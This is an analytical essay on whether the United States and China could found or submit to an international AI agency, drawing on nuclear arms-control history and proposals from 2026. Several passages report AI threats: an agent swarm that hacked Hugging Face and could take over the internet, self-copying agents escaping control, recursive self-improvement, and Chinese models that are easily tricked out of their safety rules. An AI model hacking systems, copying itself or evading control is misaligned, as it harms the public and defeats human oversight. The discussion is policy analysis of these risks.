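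A commitment problem does not rule out every agreement. The example depends on an advantage so large that the stronger side will no longer tolerate the old terms, and on a cap that does not limit the main source of that advantage. If the parties met often and gained a little from each round of compliance, neither might ever gain by breaking the deal. Fearon's argument is most worrying when both sides expect a single large shift in power.

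### The missiles that the United States left unlimited

When the first strategic arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, known as SALT, opened in November 1969, the United States was well ahead in one technology. In August 1968 it had first tested missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs), which separate in flight. The Soviet Union had not yet tested such a missile.

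Both governments proposed a ban in the spring of 1970. The American proposal would have banned testing and deployment and required inspections on Soviet territory. It would have stopped the Soviet Union before its first test, when the United States had already done much of its own testing. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, so Soviet engineers could have caught up while American production was halted. Neither government pressed the matter, and some of the American negotiators later doubted that the White House had wanted its offer to succeed.

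The United States deployed its first MIRVs that June. In May 1972 the two countries agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them about two years later. Soviet missiles were also larger, and the biggest could carry ten warheads, while the American Minuteman III carried three. By the end of the decade American strategists worried that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles, largely because of the MIRVs that the United States had declined to limit.

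Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks as Richard Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. He did not say that the two sides could have agreed on a ban, and the Soviet Union might have rejected any ban that left it without a tested weapon.

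The case supports the sceptics' prediction about behaviour. The United States, which was ahead, kept its advantage out of the agreement, and the Soviet Union would not accept a ban that kept it behind. The two countries agreed in principle to limit MIRVed missiles only in November 1974, at Vladivostok, after the Soviet Union had tested its own. The ceiling they chose was high enough to let both deploy hundreds more.

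It is much weaker evidence that refusing was wise. The American lead lasted five years, measured between the two countries' first tests, and the United States was arguably worse off once it ended. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge both governments to suspend further deployment of strategic weapons, and officials in the American arms control agency had argued for a MIRV ban. The White House heard these warnings but gave more weight to the advantage it already had. If today's leader in AI makes the same mistake, its advantage may not last as long. Experts put the American lead at only a few months in January 2026, according to *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (Tuquero, 2026).

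This history gives some reason to hope for an AI agency, since a government that studied it might see that a temporary lead is a good time to bargain. But Kissinger and Nixon missed the chance, if it was one, despite their foreign policy experience and expert advice. It would be optimistic to count on their successors to do better under pressure from companies with hundreds of billions of dollars invested.

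The same talks also produced a result that the sceptical view does not explain well. On the day they froze their launchers, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences. The Soviet Union had a working system around Moscow, but American technology was generally more advanced, so the technological leader accepted a limit. It did so partly because many in Washington doubted that missile defence would work and expected the Soviet Union to respond by building more missiles. The sceptics' prediction therefore depends on both how far ahead the leader is and how valuable it thinks victory would be.

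### If neither side knew who would be ahead

The main theoretical reply to the sceptics starts from the fact that leads change hands. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people agree more easily on rules than on outcomes. Card players can settle the rules before the deal because none of them knows what cards he will get. Once they see their cards, each will want the rule that suits his own. Brennan and Buchanan called the players' initial ignorance a veil of uncertainty. The more general a rule is and the longer it will last, the less anyone can tell whom it will favour, and the more reason everyone has to make it fair.

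The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to agreements between states in 1989. He noticed that governments negotiating over fisheries or pollution often could not predict how a rule would affect them over the years. He thought this helped them, because they spent less effort on winning a larger share and more on finding terms they could accept whatever position they ended up in.

The Moon is a small Cold War example of rivals accepting a limit. In December 1963, when nobody knew whether the United States or the Soviet Union would land there first, both supported a UN declaration that no state could claim it. They made the rule binding in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. American astronauts landed two years later and planted a flag, but their government claimed no territory. The promise was easy to keep, however, because the Moon had little military value. An AI agency would limit something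 that the United States and China consider far more important.

The argument works in AI only if both governments are unsure who will be ahead. At present they seem to have opposite expectations. Trump says the United States leads by a lot and will keep it that way, while Chinese commentators say the gap is closing and the Americans are nervous. If each government expects to come out ahead, neither sees a need for insurance, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

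Doubt about winning can also make a government compete harder. According to an article posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), Chinese companies such as DeepSeek began to close the gap in 2025, and the Trump administration responded by putting more emphasis on competition with China. By Brennan and Buchanan's logic, a shrinking lead should have made a binding rule look more attractive, but Washington looked for ways to restore the lead instead.

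Both powers must also expect the competition to continue. A country that may fall behind later has reason to want protection for whoever is behind, unless it thinks the current contest decides everything. Talk of winning AI is so damaging to the case for an agency because, if a lead in 2029 settled the matter for good, neither country would have a later position to be uncertain about.

Uncertainty about who will win can lead both sides to sign a treaty in good faith. Once one of them pulled ahead, that uncertainty would fade and the commitment problem would return, because the leader could gain by breaking its promise. Keeping it in the treaty would require something else, such as a penalty it could not avoid or a benefit it would lose by leaving.

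Agreement is harder because people who fear AI want limits within a few years, and both governments think they already know how they will compare by then. A rule that took effect in 2046 might be fairly easy to negotiate, since few officials could say with much confidence which country will lead in AI that year.

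## The argument that a leading power gains by sponsoring the agency

Several scholars of international politics argue from the history of dominant states that a leading power can gain by founding institutions, paying for them and even obeying them, and that it should do so while it still leads. They most often cite the United States after 1945, which helped create the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and NATO when it produced about half of the world's manufactured goods. Trump treats the American lead in AI as a reason to refuse rules, but if these scholars are right, Washington could sponsor an AI agency for selfish reasons.

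### Why a dominant state would pay, and why it might obey

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the depression that began in 1929 was so deep and lasted so long because the world economy had no leader. Before the First World War, Britain had kept its market open to other countries' goods and lent abroad in bad times. By 1929 it was no longer able to. The United States was, but it raised its tariffs in 1930 and did too little to stop the banking panic that spread from Austria the next year.

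Economic stability is a public good, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they help pay for it. Small countries have little reason to contribute, but a large one may gain enough to justify paying the full cost itself. Suppose an AI agency costs $1 billion a year and prevents $20 billion of damage by finding dangerous flaws in models, and that countries share this benefit in proportion to the size of their economies. A country with 1 per cent of the world economy would save $200 million, so it would lose money by funding the agency alone. A country with a quarter of the world economy would save $5 billion, so it would gain $4 billion even if it paid for the whole agency.

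This argument makes it quite plausible that the United States or China would fund an AI agency. It doesn't show that either country would admit inspectors, because the leading power in Kindleberger's account only lends money and buys imports.

The political scientist Robert Keohane gave a leading power a reason to act early. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he expected many of the institutions that the United States had founded to outlast its dominance, because institutions are easier to maintain than to create. Governments use them to learn what others are doing, to avoid starting every negotiation afresh and to build a reputation for keeping promises. They still want those services when the founder can no longer make them stay. The International Monetary Fund, for example, went on lending after 1971, when the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold and so ended the currency system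 that the fund was meant to oversee.

An American government that expected China to catch up could reason the same way. If it founded an agency in 2027 and wrote most of the rules, many of them might still be in force in 2037, when the United States could no longer persuade anyone to adopt them.

Keohane's argument explains why the founder's rules might last, but not why the founder would let them apply to itself. John Ikenberry tried to explain that in *After Victory* (2001), a study of what the winners of great wars did with their power in 1815, 1919 and 1945. A winner can order weaker states about, but they will resist, and coercing them gets harder as its power fades. It may therefore offer to consult them and follow rules that limit how it uses its strength if, in return, they accept its leadership and stay in the arrangement after it has declined. The limits have to be real, since weaker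 states fear that the leader will dominate or abandon them.

A recent American decision shows, on a small scale, what a leading power can lose without such restraint. In June 2026 the White House used an export-control order to bar two of Anthropic's models, and the company had to negotiate their release without any established procedure. Customers abroad could see how suddenly Washington might cut them off. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, wrote in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that confusing American policies could make China look like the more stable and predictable partner. A president who made such decisions under rules agreed with other countries would lose some freedom but might keep those customers.

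Most of the weaker states in Ikenberry's postwar case wanted American protection. The Soviet Union sent a delegation to the 1944 conference that designed the International Monetary Fund and then declined to join. China's position today is closer to the Soviet Union's than to that of a state that wanted protection, such as Belgium. Ikenberry's argument therefore supports an agency of American allies much better than one that the United States and China both underwrite.

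In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber gave a less flattering explanation of why countries join. He argued that powerful states can often set up an institution without the others, which takes away the situation the others preferred. Suppose a country values the present at 10, membership of a new bloc at 7 and exclusion from it at 4. Once the bloc exists, 10 is no longer available, so the country joins. It appears to consent, but it would prefer that the bloc had never been founded. Gruber applied this argument to Mexico, which sought a trade agreement with the United States after Canada had obtained one in 1988. Other scholars give more weight to the Mexican government's wish to make its market reforms hard to reverse.

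An American AI agency could recruit members the way Gruber describes. Belfield would deny advanced chips to countries without certified AI rules. Belfield also proposed that the United States and its allies build frontier AI in a joint public-private project. Access to chips would again be a main incentive to take part, and agreements with adversaries would come in the last of five phases. A middle-sized country with no laboratories of its own might well join on those terms. China already trains its own frontier models, so exclusion would hurt it less, and it could found its own bloc in response.

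### The nuclear monopoly that the United States offered to give up

The closest historical test came in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee on how to control the technology. He turned to five consultants, among them Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. David Lilienthal, who ran the government's Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the consultants. The State Department published their work that March as a report that became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

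The consultants first considered and rejected the obvious plan, under which countries would run their own nuclear plants, promise not to make bombs and admit inspectors. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to watch every ton of uranium and guess at the owner's intentions. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would take a job that involved only policing other people's work.

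They proposed instead to take the dangerous activities away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and run the plants that enriched uranium or produced plutonium. It would also do research, including on weapons, so that its staff would know what to look for. Countries could still do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence.

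Inspection would be much easier if only the authority could enrich uranium, because any other enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the other countries would be alarmed, and they would have plants of their own and some time to respond. The consultants were too hopeful about "denaturing" nuclear material, a technical method meant to let countries use it for power but not easily for bombs.

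An AI agency of this design would go beyond the top rung of the ladder by owning the largest data centers and training the most capable models itself, instead of licensing others to do so.

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American position to the UN. Baruch kept most of the report but wanted punishment to be certain for any country that broke the rules. The five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its decisions, so he proposed that none of them could use a veto to protect a violator. The report had left the order of events largely open, but Baruch specified that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls and penalties were working. He announced the plan on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse five days later.

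| Point | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | An international authority | An international authority, with looser control of mines | Each government |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At some stage that a treaty would set | After controls and penalties are in operation | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment for a breach | None specified; a seizure warns other countries | Certain punishment, with no veto | Each country's own criminal law; the veto stays |
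| Outside inspection | Yes, by the authority | Yes, by the authority | None at first; Moscow offered periodic inspections in 1947 |

The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so the vote did not settle the matter. The talks dragged on until 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

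Historians disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed, and some blame its terms. The Soviet Union would have disclosed its uranium deposits and given up its bomb project early, while the United States kept its weapons until the last stage. Most UN members were then friendly to Washington, so Soviet officials could expect to be outvoted on whether that stage had arrived. Acheson thought the demand for punishment only gave Moscow a reason to refuse, since punishing a great power would mean war with or without a vote.

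The American government was also hedging. It exploded two atomic bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll in July, while the delegates were negotiating. That same month Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm. Barton Bernstein argued in *The Quest for Security* (1974) that neither government was willing to take the risks an agreement required, and that American officials wanted to keep their advantage as long as they could.

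Others doubt that better terms would have helped. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch spoke. David Holloway, who used Soviet sources for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), found it hard to imagine a different outcome while Stalin was in charge. Any serious plan would also have sent foreigners into a country that kept even ordinary economic statistics secret.

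The original report might have failed in Washington too. A treaty needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and that summer Congress passed a law that stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb. The Senate never voted on whether to hand the plants to an international authority, because the Soviet Union refused to agree.

These explanations are compatible, and together they suggest that Baruch's changes made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse but were not the main reason it did. The evidence about Stalin is strong, and in his proposal Gromyko objected to international ownership itself, which was already in the original report.

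The episode counts against the claim that a leader never offers to limit itself. The United States proposed a more demanding arrangement than anything either government has suggested for AI. Its reasons fit Keohane's and Ikenberry's arguments, since the consultants believed that the American monopoly could only be temporary and wanted to use it while it lasted. But the United States would have given up little until the final stage, and it would have had a large say in when that stage came. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, studies the plan for lessons about other powerful technologies and concludes that radical schemes of this kind can win broad support, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical".

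The Soviet Union, as the follower, would not give up building a bomb because the United States promised to disarm later. Its counter-proposal asked the United States to take the equivalent risk by destroying its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. A better timetable, with both sides giving something up at each step, might reduce the problem of one side having to take the risk first. It could not remove the problem, because American scientists would still know how to make a bomb after the United States had destroyed its last one.

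Truman also had the advantage that his government owned the bomb plants, so he could offer them without needing private owners to agree. Today, private companies own most American frontier AI, and a president who wanted to put it under international management would first have to buy, seize or regulate it.

### OpenAI's American-led agency

On 13 May 2026, as Trump arrived in Beijing, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters in Washington that the company would support a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. He argued that the United States had an opportunity to use its lead in AI to create one, according to The Star's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI governance body with US, China*. OpenAI would itself have to follow the body's rules.

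Lehane suggested that the body could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that governments could build it by connecting the American testing center at the Commerce Department with other countries' AI safety institutes. Connecting the institutes is on the third rung, common testing standards. Each institute would still answer to its own government, and the American one would continue to judge American models.

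An AI agency modeled on the atomic agency would not necessarily bind its sponsor. Under the non-proliferation treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, while the United States and China choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency that copied this arrangement could have the right to inspect a data center in Brazil but not one in Texas. Lehane did not say whether OpenAI wanted that exemption.

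OpenAI did ask the United States for one binding rule, requiring government researchers to evaluate the most advanced models. The rule would constrain OpenAI and its competitors, but the American government would make the decisions. The administration preferred a voluntary scheme and had already rejected global governance of AI.

David Sacks was a little more open to talks. He thought the two countries might agree on new cybersecurity standards, but said the results would be "a little bit limited" because the two still had to protect themselves from each other, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*.

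### Hassabis's American watchdog

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a more detailed plan two months later, titled *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that the United States start alone, with a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The industry funds that organisation, and a federal regulator oversees it.

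The new body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for up to 30 days before release so that testers could check whether they helped with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether they showed signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The rules could cover models from any country, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

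AI companies would provide most of the funding for the U.S.-led watchdog that Demis Hassabis has proposed. Independent experts would hold a majority on its board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). That majority might reassure people who worry that an industry would go easy on itself. Hassabis briefed the administration before publishing his proposal and described its response as "very positive". He wanted the watchdog to be working before the end of the year.

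His plan would constrain American companies considerably, and its later stage would let a regulator keep a model off the market. It would not bind the American government, which would oversee the regulator and could presumably overrule it. The tests apply before release, so they would not cover a model that a laboratory used only internally. Trump had already weakened his own voluntary testing program for fear of losing ground to China, so he would probably resist a compulsory version that could halt an American release.

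For Chinese companies, the plan works as Gruber described. They would have no part in founding the body, but would have to pass its tests or give up American customers. That is a real incentive for a company that sells to American businesses, but a weak one for a laboratory that sells mainly in China or gives its models away. The requirement would give the body no power over training inside China, and a slowdown that covered only American laboratories would face the objection that it let China catch up.

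Hassabis hoped that other countries would use the American framework as the starting point for shared standards. This is plausible, because an international agency of the kind Belfield described would need national regulators to supervise, and a working American regulator would give it at least one. The United States would still have to decide whether to accept that supervision, a decision Hassabis left for later.

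### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further than the United States in one respect, by using a treaty to found an organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. Another eight, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

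By 9 November there were 38 founding members, according to Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, as Xinhua reported. China was the first to ratify the agreement, in a 6 November decision by its legislature's standing committee that Beijing Daily published. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa are among the signatories. The first 37, listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, do not include the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union. Any state may apply to join.

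The law professor Magliveras (2026) went through the agreement article by article. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO's functions include matching countries that need AI with countries that supply it, training people, encouraging open-source development, and coordinating rules and technical standards, but not inspection or licensing. On the ladder, WAICO is a forum that might one day reach the third rung.

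WAICO's funding would come mainly from annual contributions. A council of all the members will set these using the payment classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. Companies, individuals and other governments may donate if the council approves, and WAICO may earn money from its projects. The size of the budget and China's share of it are still unclear, though Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

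That makes China look rather like Kindleberger's leader, paying for something useful that poorer countries could not easily afford, but it expects something in return. Blablová thought WAICO might serve China mostly by gathering states that would back it at the UN and by opening markets for Chinese AI. She also suspected that it largely brought together projects China already ran with individual countries. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 saw it as a parallel institution meant to make China's state-centred approach to AI seem normal.

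WAICO is outside the UN, although China had wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. António Guterres did not seem to object. He attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

WAICO's voting rules are surprisingly generous to members other than its sponsor, China. The council tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision. Magliveras mentions no Chinese veto. If all 38 signatories joined, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those 26 could outvote China. Magliveras thought WAICO might eventually adopt legally binding principles on AI.

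In practice China has little to fear from this. Many members want Chinese training, models and investment, and a country that dislikes a decision can leave with a year's notice. Most members also have limited technical capabilities, as SESEC noted, so a strict rule about frontier AI would affect almost only Chinese companies, while their American competitors stayed outside it. China has no reason to propose such a rule, and the other members have little reason to start a dispute over one.

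A modest constraint is easier to imagine. Blablová cited studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules than comparable Western models. Countries that adopt those Chinese models would benefit from better testing and could ask for it in the council. If Chinese developers then had to meet a safety standard that other members had helped to write, WAICO would have begun to constrain China, its sponsor.

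## The argument that shared danger would make the two joint guarantors

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026, Bengio called uncontrolled AI a threat that "none can contain alone". If he is right, the United States and China might each accept limits on their own companies in exchange for limits on the other's. Self-interest alone would be enough, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, provided both governments understood how bad the outcome could be.

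At least three dangers give the two governments quite different reasons to sign, though people who make this argument often speak as if there were only one.

### Three dangers

The United States and China share the danger of losing control of an AI system more evenly than any other. An AI agent that copies itself across the internet will not stop at a border, so an American laboratory's mistake could hurt China however careful Chinese laboratories are. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that hacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

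A country that slows down alone falls behind and gets little protection, because its rival may still make the mistake. If both slow down, both gain time to learn how to control their systems. An agreement would help by making each country's restraint depend on the other's. Bessent came close to this reasoning on 8 September when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress noted that he might or might not be willing to reconsider if China cooperated.

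The same think tank thought the Chinese Communist Party had a selfish reason to cooperate, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. But the think tank also suspected that Chinese leaders trusted their control of Chinese labs and were more afraid of a rushed American release. If so, Beijing would have a good reason to want limits on American companies but a much weaker reason to accept limits on its own.

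A rival's sudden dominance, by contrast, would hurt only one side. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly helped to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). If this continued, a lead of a few months might grow too large to close. An agreement could slow this process so that neither country suddenly fell too far behind to catch up.

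*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified American-Chinese deal of this kind, proposed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It would prohibit rapid self-improvement, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 instead of within a few years. The data centers that train frontier models would also publish their methods. That would make a secret leap much harder, but it would give the leader's techniques to the follower. A government that expects to dominate will see little to gain from such a deal.

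The country leading the AI race might reconsider if its success could provoke an attack. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asked how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might try to wreck the American program before the advantage became usable. The United States once considered similar action against China's nuclear program. In 1963 John F. Kennedy's administration studied ways to stop the program and sounded out Moscow about it. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

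An agreement with inspections would let a frightened government find out if its rival was really close to a breakthrough before deciding whether to attack. The danger of such an attack gives a country confident of its lead the best reason to sign, since the danger grows with the lead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety founder Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a condition they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return.

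Their version relies on sabotage. Each government spies on the other's laboratories. If it sees a bid for superintelligence that would let one country dominate, it starts with covert measures, such as corrupting a training run. If those fail, it can attack the power supply or cooling systems, and as a last resort it can bomb the data center. A government that expects this response has little reason to make such a bid. The three thought that something like this already existed, because large data centers are easier to disable than to defend. To make the arrangement more stable, they wanted governments to spell out what would provoke them and to build data centers away from cities.

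CAIS, Hendrycks's organisation, recommended deterrence to the Trump administration as one of three pillars of AI policy, alongside competitiveness and keeping advanced chips out of the wrong hands. If deterrence worked well, the United States and China could restrain each other without an agency.

Critics doubt that shared danger would make the two countries joint guarantors. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, argued that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, but to stop a rival's AI project a government would have to strike before anything had happened, relying on its spies' guesses about what a training run might produce. It would be tempted to strike early, and bombing a data center in the United States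 or China could start a war between nuclear powers.

David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, raised a related problem the same year. Deterrence needs a line both sides can see, but researchers can find a much better training method without changing anything visible from outside. Once an AI system has begun to improve itself, it may be too late to intervene. Sabotage may also gain less time than its planners hope. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

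Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not need certainty, since even a moderate risk of losing an expensive project can discourage a government from starting it. They also thought talks could clarify the red lines. Their reply is reasonable, but it also supports much of the case for an agreement, because two governments that had defined a dangerous training run, and could check whether one was under way, would be much less likely to attack by mistake.

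### What the advocates want

Bengio asked the Security Council for more than almost anyone else with a public role in the debate has sought. He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines and nuclear plants, and he wanted developers to show independent experts that a system was safe before training it. Licensing is on the top rung of the ladder, though he did not say whether national regulators or an international body should issue the licences. He also did not propose a bargain between two powers. He objected that people in "a handful of countries" were making decisions that affect everyone, and this objection would also apply to an agreement drawn up only by Washington and Beijing.

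The fullest design for joint guarantors is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted dangerous research and capped training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took in 2023. The coalition would enforce the cap by tracking AI chips. Existing models would stay in use. Under the proposal, the United States would give up its lead, which no American administration has been willing to do.

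Amodei wants much less. His plan begins with evaluators who work inside each company with the same access as its employees, much as some regulators place supervisors inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said the United States should seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

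The embedded evaluators matter most for an agreement with China, because they could show whether a company was keeping its promises. But they would reassure Chinese officials only if those officials trusted them, and METR, the evaluator Amodei named, is an American organisation.

Altman asked for even less. Ma (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* that, days before the September summit, Altman said it would be "a wonderful accomplishment" if the two countries agreed on some shared standards and testing. Shared testing is only on the third rung, but he thought such a deal would earn both presidents the Nobel Peace Prize.

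Many of the people who build these systems share the concern. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories, who later numbered more than 1,300, included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown.

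Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared AI laboratories to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who would both do better by cooperating, but who each do better by defecting whatever the other does. A laboratory sees the race this way if it fears only its competitors. If it also fears its own system, it may prefer to slow down as long as the others do the same, and then it mainly needs to know that they have. IFP, a Washington think tank, accordingly recommended using the American-Chinese dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

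Chinese scholars have made similar arguments. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, shared the concern that one country might mistake the other's AI accident for an attack. Xiao, the deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, proposed two measures, neither of which would allow foreign inspections: emergency contact points and a joint technical working group to compare testing methods and rules for reporting incidents.

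Other Chinese scientists have accepted stricter limits, at least in principle. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, several of them, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, joined Bengio and other Western researchers in declaring that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They were speaking for themselves, and the closest thing to an official signal was a post by China's state broadcaster before the September talks. The broadcaster asked both sides to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from technological competition, and wanted the United States to show first that any rules bound its own companies. The Center for American Progress also quoted a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

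The two governments may not fear the same things as the scientists. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a security policy centre in Geneva, listed four dangers on which major powers were converging: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It described the last as the most debated. The case for joint guarantors depends mostly on that last danger, because a government worried mainly about terrorists using chatbots can address that threat without accepting any limit on its own laboratories.

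### How Washington and Moscow policed each other

Altman told the Security Council that countries "who compete and don't always like each other very much" had cooperated before over a powerful new technology (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). The best examples are two treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences because they endangered both the United States and the Soviet Union. If one country could shoot down incoming missiles, it might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation. The other would build more missiles to make sure some got through, and in a crisis it might fire them early. Both were therefore safer if neither had much of a defence. The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they cut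 this to one site.

The United States and the Soviet Union watched each other with satellites and other intelligence equipment instead of admitting inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or hide anything from it. They created the Standing Consultative Commission to handle disputes. It was a small body of officials from both countries who met in private in Geneva at least twice a year.

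The commission settled some problems quietly. In 1975 American officials complained that Soviet crews' use of an air-defence radar in tests could help the Soviet Union build a missile defence, and the activity soon stopped. Soviet officials complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked their satellites' view, and the United States made the shelters smaller. Each government could change its behaviour without admitting wrongdoing.

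The commission could not settle a larger dispute. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward. Soviet officials insisted for years that this one was for tracking spacecraft, and the commission had no power to overrule them. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not admit the violation until 1989. Still, the Americans had found the radar long before it was ready to use, so they had time to respond.

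The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 reached the fourth rung. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them. Satellites could not show what was inside a factory or a closed railway car, so each side sent inspectors to the other's bases to count missiles and watch their destruction. For 13 years American inspectors also lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked what left it. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

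The United States had spent years demanding strict inspections that it expected Moscow to refuse. When Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the principle in 1987, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could demand entry to secret American sites, and they dropped their proposal for inspections anywhere at any time. The two sides agreed instead on a list of sites that could be inspected.

An AI agreement would have to check something harder to count. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, called it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that negotiators can count and cap, since AI is useful for almost everything and countries compete over the chips, energy and skilled people that produce it. This is a serious objection to limiting AI in general, but a weaker one to limiting very large training runs, which need thousands of chips in one place or in closely linked places. MacCarthy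 and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, were more cautious and wanted the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, with nothing to negotiate.

### Why there was no agency, and what one would add

The two superpowers did all this without an independent agency, for good reasons. They were the only parties to both treaties, and each trusted its own satellites and inspectors more than it would have trusted a neutral country's. Outside inspectors would also have learned things about missiles that neither government wanted other countries to know. And an agency could not have forced a superpower to do anything. The only real penalty for cheating was that the other side would withdraw, and the United States eventually withdrew from both treaties.

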